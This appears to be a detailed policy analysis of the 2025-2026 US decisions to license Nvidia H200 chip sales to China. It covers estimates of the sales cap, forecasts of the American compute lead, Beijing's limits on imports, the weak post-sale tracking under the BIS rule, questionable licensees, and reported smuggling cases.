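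The cluster would also need up to 420 megawatts of electricity for the chips alone, since each H200 draws up to 700 watts. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* puts the total at 1.37 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment, or about 820 megawatts for the cluster.

GPT-4 and Grok 4 are also old benchmarks. McGuire reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If Grok 4 was typical of its time and the trend continued, a leading run in December 2026 would use nearly eight times as much computing power as Grok 4 did. The 600,000 chips would then provide about half of what a leading American developer was using. That would be enough to train a very capable model, but not enough to put a Chinese company ahead through computing power alone.

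### Where the figure of 900,000 comes from

The January rule caps sales of each chip model to China at half of that model's American shipments. Exporters report these shipments to BIS when they apply for a licence, as Baker McKenzie explains, so outsiders have to estimate them. Many accounts state that the rule lets China buy about 900,000 chips, but that number does not appear in it.

The figure seems to come from CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), published on January 16, three days after BIS issued the rule. CNAS started with Epoch's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. It assumed that 2 million of these were H200s, because the H200 didn't reach customers until the second quarter of 2024. It also assumed that 85 percent of the H200s went to American customers, since the United States had roughly that share of the world's AI computing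 power outside China. Half of the resulting 1.7 million chips is 850,000. AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more, for a total of 890,000.

The least certain figure is the 2 million, which CNAS inferred from the timing of sales. The 85 percent is also a proxy, because it describes where computing power was in early 2025 rather than who bought H200s. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* instead treated all 2 million H200s as American purchases, which gave a cap of about 1 million. The Institute for Progress also gave a figure of up to 1 million chips. These estimates are close largely because they rest on similar guesses about Nvidia's past sales, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

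*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates the cap as 890,000 but describes the American sales behind it as a single year's, whereas CNAS had counted every H200 sold since 2024. A cap based on annual sales would shrink as Americans stopped buying Hopper chips, while one based on cumulative sales can only rise.

Analysts disagreed about how far the cap would rise. CNAS expected little change because American buyers had moved on to Blackwell. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* expected the cap to grow at first by 150,000 chips a quarter and then level off. The cap could also be much higher if BIS licensed every eligible type of chip. CNAS calculated that including the H100 and AMD's other eligible chips would raise the total to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. CNAS thought this unlikely because the administration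 would want to collect the 25 percent tariff, which applied only to the H200 and the MI325X.

### Projections of the American lead

Analysts have published several forecasts of how much H200 sales would reduce the American lead, but the forecasts compare different things. Two of the figures in the last column below are the author's calculations from the forecasters' numbers.

| Forecast | Comparison | Without H200 sales | With H200 sales |
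|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, December 2025 | United States to China, computing power produced in 2026 | 21 to 49 times | 1.2 to 6.7 times, with no limit on sales |
| McGuire, December 2025 | Nvidia to Huawei, 2026 | about 25 times | about 7 times, with 3 million H200s (author's arithmetic) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Nvidia to Huawei, 2026 | about 26 times | about 12 times, with 900,000 H200s (author's arithmetic) |

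The Institute for Progress gives such a wide range because it modelled nine scenarios, with different levels of Chinese demand and different effects on the supply of Blackwell chips. It assumed that the Chinese government would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies, that some smuggling would continue, and that making more H200s might leave less factory capacity for Blackwell. The range also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. If American companies made full use of it, unlimited H200 sales would leave them with a lead of 2.1 to 6.7 times. If they did not, the lead would be 1.3 to 4 times. (The study's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure.)

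The Institute for Progress had published a similar forecast in October 2025 for the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. It put the American lead at 31 times without any exports. With B30A sales, the lead fell to 4 times in a cautious scenario, and China moved slightly ahead in an aggressive one. The results for unlimited H200 sales are only moderately better for the United States. If the modelling is roughly right, withholding Blackwell chips from China would have protected little of the lead without a limit on H200 sales, which seriously weakens the argument that selling older chips is safe in itself.

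McGuire assumed that Nvidia would send China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He chose generous figures for Huawei's own production to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales. Even so, he found that the 2026 shipments would give China more computing power that year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The 3 million H200s would equal about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026, but because older chips quickly fall behind newer ones, the 4.5 million would equal only about 3 percent of what it produced in 2027.

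The January rule made both December forecasts out of date within weeks. It allowed perhaps a third of the H200s in McGuire's scenario and less than half of the 2 million or more that the Institute for Progress had expected China to buy without restrictions. Nvidia's recorded sales have been lower than the number the rule allowed.

Newer estimates of Chinese production are also higher than the January forecasts. CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. McGuire's claim that a million H200s would raise the computing power installed in China that year by 250 percent implies about 400,000. The Institute for Progress said the permitted chips would come to four times Chinese output, so it must have assumed about 250,000. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei alone would produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed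 as H200s. At that level of production, the full permitted volume would roughly double the new computing power available to China, whereas CNAS's figures had implied that it would more than triple.

Epoch did not forecast H200 sales in its estimate. It expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. Moving 900,000 of them to China would leave Nvidia's other customers with about 22.1 million and bring China's total to about 1.8 million, hence the ratio of 12. The ratio leaves out other chipmakers in both countries and assumes Huawei's chips run at their advertised speeds. Huawei's 2026 output also drew on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch expected to run out during the year, so the figure may not be a good guide to 2027.

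These ratios compare annual chip production, and the gap in chips already installed is much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which is close to Kahl's estimate of January 2026. China's share includes smuggled chips and those Nvidia sold there legally before the controls tightened. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s, so 900,000 H200s would have increased China's stock by a little under half. The smuggling estimate could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction.

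A single batch of H200s matters less each year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A rule that allowed sales of newer chips as they came out would be a greater danger to the American lead. McGuire calculated that applying the 50 percent formula to Blackwell in 2027 could let China buy 2.5 million of those chips, which would increase the computing power it installed that year by more than 1,000 percent.

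### How much larger the December step was

Each chip allowed under the December decision can do 6.7 times as much arithmetic as the H20 allowed in August, and has about 1.5 times the memory and 1.2 times the bandwidth. Comparing the total computing power allowed by the two decisions also requires the number of chips. The government published no limit on H20 sales, but Nvidia's August 2025 estimate of $2 billion to $5 billion a quarter gives a rough guide. At the Institute for Progress's price of $11,500 per chip, that would be about 170,000 to 430,000 H20s a quarter, or 0.7 million to 1.7 million a year.

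Those H20s would have matched the arithmetic throughput of about 100,000 to 260,000 H200s. The 900,000 H200s that BIS later seemed ready to permit would provide three and a half to nine times as much, so the December decision was several times larger than the August one for training. But a year of H20 sales would have matched the memory bandwidth of 580,000 to 1.45 million H200s. For running models, the August decision could therefore have given China between about two-thirds and one and a half times what the H200 cap allowed.

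This comparison extrapolates Nvidia's estimate for one quarter to a whole year, and Chinese customers bought almost no H20s under the August licences. Still, critics who mainly feared that China would train a model to rival the best American ones had good reason to consider the December decision much worse than the August one. For those who, like Amodei, also worried about China running AI on a large scale, the August decision was potentially about as serious.

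## What reached China and how Beijing responded

Far fewer chips reached China than the licences allowed. Chinese customers bought almost no H20s after August 2025. By November 2026, probably no more than about 100,000 H200s had entered the mainland under licence, although BIS had approved nearly nine times as many chips. The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to use Chinese chips wherever they could. Too few chips were sold to judge what large sales would have done for Chinese AI. Washington also found it hard to make China depend on Nvidia just by offering to sell.

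### The H20 before and after August 2025

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 percent in 2021 to 13 percent in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). But Nvidia was growing so quickly that its sales to China and Hong Kong rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion over the same years. The controls of 2022 and 2023 changed which chips China bought and probably slowed the growth in its purchases, but did not end the trade.

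Nvidia sold about 400,000 H20s in the quarter before the April 2025 restriction and about 5,000 under the August licences, based on the Institute for Progress's price for the chip.

Beijing began discouraging purchases before the licences arrived. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors" that would let someone track it or switch it off remotely. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

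The regulator's worry was reasonable, even if it may also have been looking for an excuse to favor Huawei. The Strategy recommends chips that report their location and shut down outside a permitted area, and members of Congress were proposing something similar. A Chinese company that relied on such chips would give Washington the means to disable its data center. Compute security therefore conflicts with the plan to make China dependent on American chips, because Beijing will be less willing to rely on a chip the more control Washington keeps over it after the sale.

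### The H200 from approval to delivery

After Trump approved H200 sales to China, Nvidia told Chinese customers in December 2025 that it planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips from existing stock by mid-February, according to tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*, a Croatian version of a Reuters report. Beijing had not approved any purchases. Its economic planning agency and industry ministry were still asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what they would use them for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

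The companies wanted the chips enough to negotiate over the American conditions. In early 2026 the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed terms, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports this from a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. It is unclear whether the department adopted any edits.

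Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters applied to BIS to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. Brian Mast published the figures on November 19, 2026, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). About ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 by May, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

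The total is close to the cap of 890,000 that CNAS estimated in January, but this seems to be a coincidence. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists about 225,000 AMD chips among the approvals, in three batches of roughly 75,000 for Didi and for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. CNAS had expected the rule to let AMD sell China the equivalent of only about 40,000 H200s. Either AMD had sold far more of these chips to Americans than CNAS thought, or BIS approved more than the rule would let AMD ship.

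On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026)).

ByteDance and Tencent received the first mainland deliveries in August, after Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Anonymous sources told Reuters that by early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong (*Nvidia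 chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

On November 17 Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, reported the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales for the quarter to October 25 and said that the company was no longer shipping those products to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang's scandal and the political pressure that followed are an obvious explanation. Another is that Nvidia had little reason to ship more chips that China wasn't letting in. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

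Stopping was also cheap. The licensed sales made up about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

### Why the chips could be in China and not in China

American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so an H200 shipped there needs the same licence as one shipped to the mainland. Once it arrives, American officials can count it as an export to China. China's customs service, however, treats Hong Kong as a separate territory, so a chip that crosses from there into Shenzhen is an import, and Beijing decides whether to allow it.

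The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had therefore apparently cleared the American controls but not yet the Chinese ones. In the meantime, they were of little use to Chinese AI. Running them all would take about 820 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong cannot supply enough power for the chips that have to stay there.

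A stock like this would still be useful to Beijing. Based on Epoch AI's figures, admitting all 600,000 chips would increase China's end-of-2025 AI computing power by about 30 percent. Beijing could admit them if Huawei ran short of chips or a Chinese developer fell badly behind. Washington might object, but it would have trouble recovering chips from a warehouse in Hong Kong.

### Figures that do not fit together

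The $2.4 billion is far too little to have paid for 600,000 H200s, since each would have cost only $4,000. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier, according to one of the sources in AsiaOne. Even the earlier price comes to roughly $35,000 for each chip and its share of the server. If Nvidia charged $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would have bought about 70,000 to 95,000 of them. The true number of H200s is probably lower still, because Financial Express points out that the $2.4 billion covers every licensed Hopper product and that Nvidia did not give a separate figure for the H200.

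The revenue fits the reported deliveries to the mainland. If "several" companies means four to eight, then at 10,000 chips each they received 40,000 to 80,000. Small quantities also arrived by indirect routes.

The chips in Hong Kong are harder to account for. Nvidia normally includes Hong Kong in its figures for China, so it should have reported any chips it sold there. Kessler's testimony also implies that nearly all of them arrived after the middle of July, at more than 35,000 a week. They would use up more than 90 percent of the approvals granted by May, excluding AMD's known share, though BIS may have issued more licences since.

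One possible explanation is that Nvidia, or a company that builds servers for it, still owned most of the stock. A company usually records a sale when the buyer takes control of the goods, so chips that Chinese customers had ordered but could not yet import might not count as revenue. That would fit Feldgoise's remark about refused deliveries. The sources may also have been wrong about the number, or have been counting orders. US customs records could probably settle the question, since 600,000 H200s passing through the United States for testing should have incurred roughly $4 billion to $5 billion in tariffs. Until someone publishes such records, the estimate of about 100,000 chips or fewer on the mainland is much more reliable than the one for Hong Kong.

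Reports also differ on the allowances for individual companies. Mathur lists 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, while *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* (Arora, 2026) gives a total of 150,000, which apparently includes the AMD chips approved for a Tencent subsidiary. James's figure of up to 100,000 per company matches neither, but he was writing in August and the committee's documents end in May.

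### What Beijing wanted from the H200

Beijing did want some of the chips. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models but should favor Chinese processors for running them. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The technology publication The Information first reported this, and AsiaOne repeated it.

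This division closely matches the hardware's strengths because the H200's advantage is greatest in training. Running a finished model is easier to move to Chinese chips, and a company can spread the work over many small groups of machines. By importing H200s for training and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and other Chinese firms, Beijing could get the help it most needed while its chipmakers kept most of their customers.

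This was close to the worst way to divide the market for Washington. Beijing's policy directed H200s to training, the use that most worried critics of the H200 decision. It also reserved for Chinese chips the part of the market likely to grow most as more people use AI, which worked against supporters' hope of taking customers from Huawei. The small number of H200s limited both effects.

In December 2025, Chinese officials also discussed protecting their industry by making companies buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips with every H200, according to tportal. Such a rule would mean that each H200 sale also brought sales to Nvidia's Chinese competitors, which is nearly the opposite of what Lutnick had described on television.

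China's internet companies had different interests from their government. They had to serve more and more users and compete with each other, and they were willing to pay for Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion (AsiaOne). That is over 14 times the licensed Hopper sales of the autumn quarter. The orders might not be filled, and Beijing could block these cards too, but the companies clearly still wanted Nvidia's products after more than a year with hardly any legal supply of its data center chips.

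### Whether sales or bans changed Chinese chip production

If sales create dependence, Chinese chipmakers should grow faster when Washington keeps Nvidia out and more slowly when it lets Nvidia in. The events of 2025 and 2026 test this only partly, because Beijing kept imports low even when Washington allowed them. From April 2025 to August 2026, Chinese companies could legally buy few Nvidia data center chips, whatever American policy was.

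Chinese production seems to have grown a good deal over this period, but the amount is uncertain. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Compared with Epoch's estimate for 2026, the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, that figure suggests output grew at least fourfold in a year. But Kessler was defending the controls and had a reason to prefer a low number. Other analysts thought Huawei would make several times as many chips in 2025, partly from components it had obtained from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, before the United States closed that route.

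Huawei's output depends mainly on factories and memory. Its main manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC), cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the smallest features on a chip, because the Dutch government does not let ASML, the only company that makes them, sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times. This takes longer, and each extra step can misalign the pattern and ruin the chip, so fewer of the chips on each wafer work.

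Memory may limit China's production of AI chips more than SMIC's capacity to make processors does. The processors are of little use without enough high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei has been drawing down its stockpile while Chinese memory companies develop their own version.

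Nvidia's sales in China don't directly affect either limit, though they may lower the prices Huawei can charge. Any effect on output would come later, through profits, since a more profitable company can build more factories and hire more engineers.

Investors expected an effect like this in November 2026. The day after Washington announced new limits on China's access to chips abroad, SMIC's shares rose as much as 9 percent, while those of the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). One day of trading is better evidence of expected profits than of how many chips SMIC can make.

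The developers' choices are better evidence for Huang's argument. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training the next generation of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's for its next flagship models (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). These companies employ some of China's best AI engineers, and the software they write for Chinese chips will make those chips easier for others to use. American restrictions probably contributed to the change. But Alibaba also had an American licence for 75,000 H200s by May 2026, and Beijing kept most of them out.

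The tripling in the price of H200 servers is evidence against Huang's warning that Nvidia would lose China for good if it stayed out. After 18 months with little legal supply, Chinese buyers were paying far more for Nvidia's chips than before. Some of that increase must reflect a general shortage of computing power, but it still suggests that Chinese developers' preference for Nvidia fades slowly, and that Washington could have waited a few years before deciding whether to sell.

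Trump no longer seemed to think the sales mattered much. "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go," he said on November 20, 2026 (AsiaOne, *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China*, 2026). His statement is compatible with the view that older chips are safe to sell, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep China dependent on American technology, which works only if China buys many chips.

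### Beijing's reaction to the November 2026 rule

On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centers and from obtaining them through several other countries. Beijing objected strongly to the rule, although it had spent most of a year keeping H200s out of the mainland. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the measures economic coercion (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

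Beijing's two positions are partly compatible, because limits on imports let it decide how much American computing power its companies use at home, while the November rule takes a similar decision away from it. Rented chips also mattered far more to Chinese AI than the licensed H200s had. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, though Kress said other customers would take up the supply. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

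The rule also threatened a bargain between the two governments. Since their 2025 trade truce, Washington had mostly held back from new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing to the United States, according to The Business Times. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled on November 27. American companies need these materials for products from chips to ammunition.

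On November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China's commerce ministry extended the suspension, and a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets shortly afterwards. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, saying that China was having "some patience" but still had "many options". Xi was preparing for a leadership congress in 2027 and had reasons to keep relations stable. He was also due to see Trump again in December and may have hoped to persuade him in person to soften the rule.

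Huang's return as chief executive in late November did not make Beijing much more optimistic. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the decisive question was whether Washington would change the restrictions themselves (The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US*). It is unclear whether Nvidia has since resumed its licensed shipments. On November 20, Trump said his administration was discussing an agreement with China. But Guo only referred to China's earlier statements on export controls when a reporter asked him three days later whether Beijing was in talks to buy older American chips (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*).

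On December 4, Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain". By then Beijing had proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and are trained on sensitive data, but it had not carried out the countermeasures it threatened in November. The trade truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027.

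## Whether Washington could keep track of the chips

Under the Strategy's test, a licensed sale to China is acceptable only if the American government knows where the chips are and who uses them until someone scraps them. BIS's January 2026 rule for the H200 required a good deal of information about Chinese buyers before a sale but very little afterwards. BIS also approved at least two companies whose offices looked deserted when reporters visited. Even so, smugglers seem to have brought far more untracked chips into China than licensed exporters did. In November 2026 the administration restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are easier for Washington to watch than the ones it had approved for sale to China.

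### What the January rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists nine things an exporter must certify or supply to have an application reviewed case by case. Most concern the chip, the American market or the customer at the time of sale.

To qualify, a chip must fall below ceilings on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, and the H200 is well below both. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This requirement prevents Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800, the H800 and the H20.

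Applying the cap of half the American volume requires BIS to know how many chips have gone to each country. BIS counts the chips as they leave, so it does not need to locate them afterward.

To protect American buyers, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that it will not take factory capacity away from chips of similar or greater sophistication meant for American users.

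The testing requirement does little to help Washington track the chips. The American laboratory only has to confirm that the chips' arithmetic speed, memory and links to other chips do not exceed what the exporter declared. BIS said in its press release that the tests would verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule does not give the laboratory any security feature to check. The rule could have required the laboratory to record every chip's serial number or confirm that the chip could report its location, but it does neither. The requirement does enforce the ceilings and, by bringing the chips through American customs, protect the government's 25 percent.

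The conditions on users come closest to what the Strategy recommended. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The buyer must explain how it screens its own customers and describe the physical security of its site. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. These conditions serve the Strategy's purpose and go beyond it, because they cover pariah states as well as the Chinese military.

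Under one of them, a company that rents out computing power may not transfer a model trained on the licensed chips to anyone it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would stop it from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. It is hard to see how BIS would enforce this, since nobody can tell from a finished model which chips it was trained on.

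All these certifications describe what the buyer intends to do. A buyer that later wants to resell the chips within China needs another licence, which BIS would normally refuse. This makes unauthorised resale illegal but doesn't help anyone detect it. The table compares the rule with the measures the Strategy proposed for tracking chips after a sale.

| The Strategy's measure | What the January rule requires | What officials could miss |
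|---|---|---|
| A record of each chip from sale to scrap | The buyer's identity, the number of chips and a licence for any resale | An unreported resale |
| Visits to compare chips with the inventory | None; BIS says it will "routinely confirm" certifications by methods it chooses | Chips that never reached the declared site |
| Tamper-evident cameras | None | Chips removed between visits |
| Location checks by the chip itself | None | Chips moved to another city or country |
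| Verified disposal | None | Working chips that the owner reports as broken |

BIS can set stricter conditions in an individual licence than in its published rule, and these licences are normally confidential. Nvidia said its approvals carried "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If those conditions include inventories or visits, officials know more than the published rule implies. When BIS defended its licensing that month, however, its spokesperson cited the requirements in the published rule. BIS officers can also check exported goods abroad, but in China they need the commerce ministry's cooperation.

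### Who got the licences

With so few checks after delivery, much depends on choosing the right buyers. The rule excludes anyone on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods and usually can't get one. But several approved companies had connections to companies on the list.

One of them was New Matrix, which BIS approved to assemble H200s into servers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026. When BIS approved it, New Matrix was registered at a compound outside Beijing, as were thousands of other companies. It later listed an office in an industrial park, which reporters found bare, with wires hanging from the ceiling. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity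 firm that BIS blacklisted in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire chip technology. Two analysts told the newspaper they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the New York Times.

New Matrix could assemble servers in a factory elsewhere, so an empty office does not prove that the company is fake. In that case officials would need the factory's address. The January rule requires a description of security at the final customer's site but not at the site of a company that assembles the servers first. The assembler holds all the chips for some period and could divert them before the customer receives any.

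In September the Times had found a similar case in Maginfra, another young company with a licence to assemble H200 servers. Its listed address was a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. Analysts believed that Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a large server maker that BIS blacklisted in 2023 for working with the Chinese military. The two companies share staff and patents.

These approvals may not have broken any rule, because ties to a blacklisted company do not put a buyer on the list. In September 2025 BIS had extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but two months later it suspended that rule for a year as part of the trade truce with Beijing. It is unclear whether the rule would have covered New Matrix or Maginfra. A reviewer could still have refused approval, since case-by-case review is meant to allow that kind of judgement.

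Two of the approved buyers raise concerns about military access. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology works partly from a data center owned by Range, a cloud company that also serves a satellite programme run by a provincial defence bureau. Several Yindun executives are relatives of Range's founder. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, a chipmaker that supplies the Chinese military. None of this shows that either company gave the military access to H200s. But if Yindun installed H200s in Range's data center, BIS would be relying on Yindun and Range to keep them away from a customer Range already served.

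*US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the approval that may be the most relevant to the Strategy's concern about established buyers passing technology to pariah states. ZTE, which makes telecoms equipment, agreed in 2017 to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally supplying American goods to Iran and North Korea. It is also one of the buyers BIS should be best able to supervise, because a 2018 settlement put a compliance team chosen by BIS inside the company for ten years. If BIS had applied a similar arrangement to every H200 buyer, it would have come much closer to compute security than it did with the January rule.

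The licensing records that Brian Mast released in November 2026 drew attention to another list, the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, which does not by itself prohibit exports. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD were all on it by then, and they accounted for 272,000 of the nearly 880,000 approved chips, or about 31 percent. But Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, withdrew them, and did not list them again until June, after BIS had approved their licences. Only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved its 150,000 chips, about 17 percent of the total. The 31 percent figure is therefore a fair measure of the share BIS approved for companies the Pentagon distrusts, but it overstates the share BIS approved despite a designation then in force.

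BIS approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that exporters asked to send, but this seems to reflect limits on quantity more than strict vetting. Alibaba sought roughly 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000, the limit for each customer according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested. Buyers could use approved distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn, according to the same report, so officials would have to trust another company's records.

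Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, said the approvals raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had carried out "any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the council, worried that neither the department nor Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the licence terms. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressured his staff to speed up approvals.

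BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. Its spokesman told the Times that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). More officers would help if BIS tried to track chips after a sale. The penalties show that BIS punishes some violations, but they don't explain why it approved New Matrix. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. The risk of dependence is a reason for the military to avoid Nvidia's chips when it has a good alternative, but in 2026 Huawei's chips were slower and scarce.

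These reports show that BIS was willing to approve a company without resolving, at least in public, who was behind it. They describe a minority of the roughly two dozen companies that BIS had cleared by November, and reporters naturally looked for the suspicious ones, so the reports don't show that most H200s went to the wrong people. Few H200s had reached the mainland, and nobody has publicly traced one from a licensed buyer to an unauthorised user.

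### Chips that arrived without a licence

On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Justice Department unsealed a case against people accused of smuggling the same chips there, from an investigation it called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the department, a Texas businessman named Alan Hao Hsu and his associates exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, or around 5,000 chips at $25,000 to $35,000 each. Hsu and his company had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged two other men and accused one of them of having workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. False paperwork then described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

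The smugglers in this case evaded a system that relied on paperwork. The January rule also relies mainly on paperwork, although BIS at least knows which buyers have applied for a licence. A chip that reported its own location could have exposed the scheme however it was labelled.

A larger operation allegedly ran through Inspur's American subsidiary, which changed its name to Aivres after BIS blacklisted its parent. IANS's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Aivres supplied at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to China between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was servers that reached China through Southeast Asia and were built with Blackwell chips, which Trump had said China could not have. Officials had begun to look into the business, but the Times thought Aivres might have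 used gaps in the law, so some of the trade may have been legal. If the figures are right, one blacklisted company's network delivered Blackwell servers worth more than Nvidia earned from its licensed Hopper sales in the autumn of 2026.

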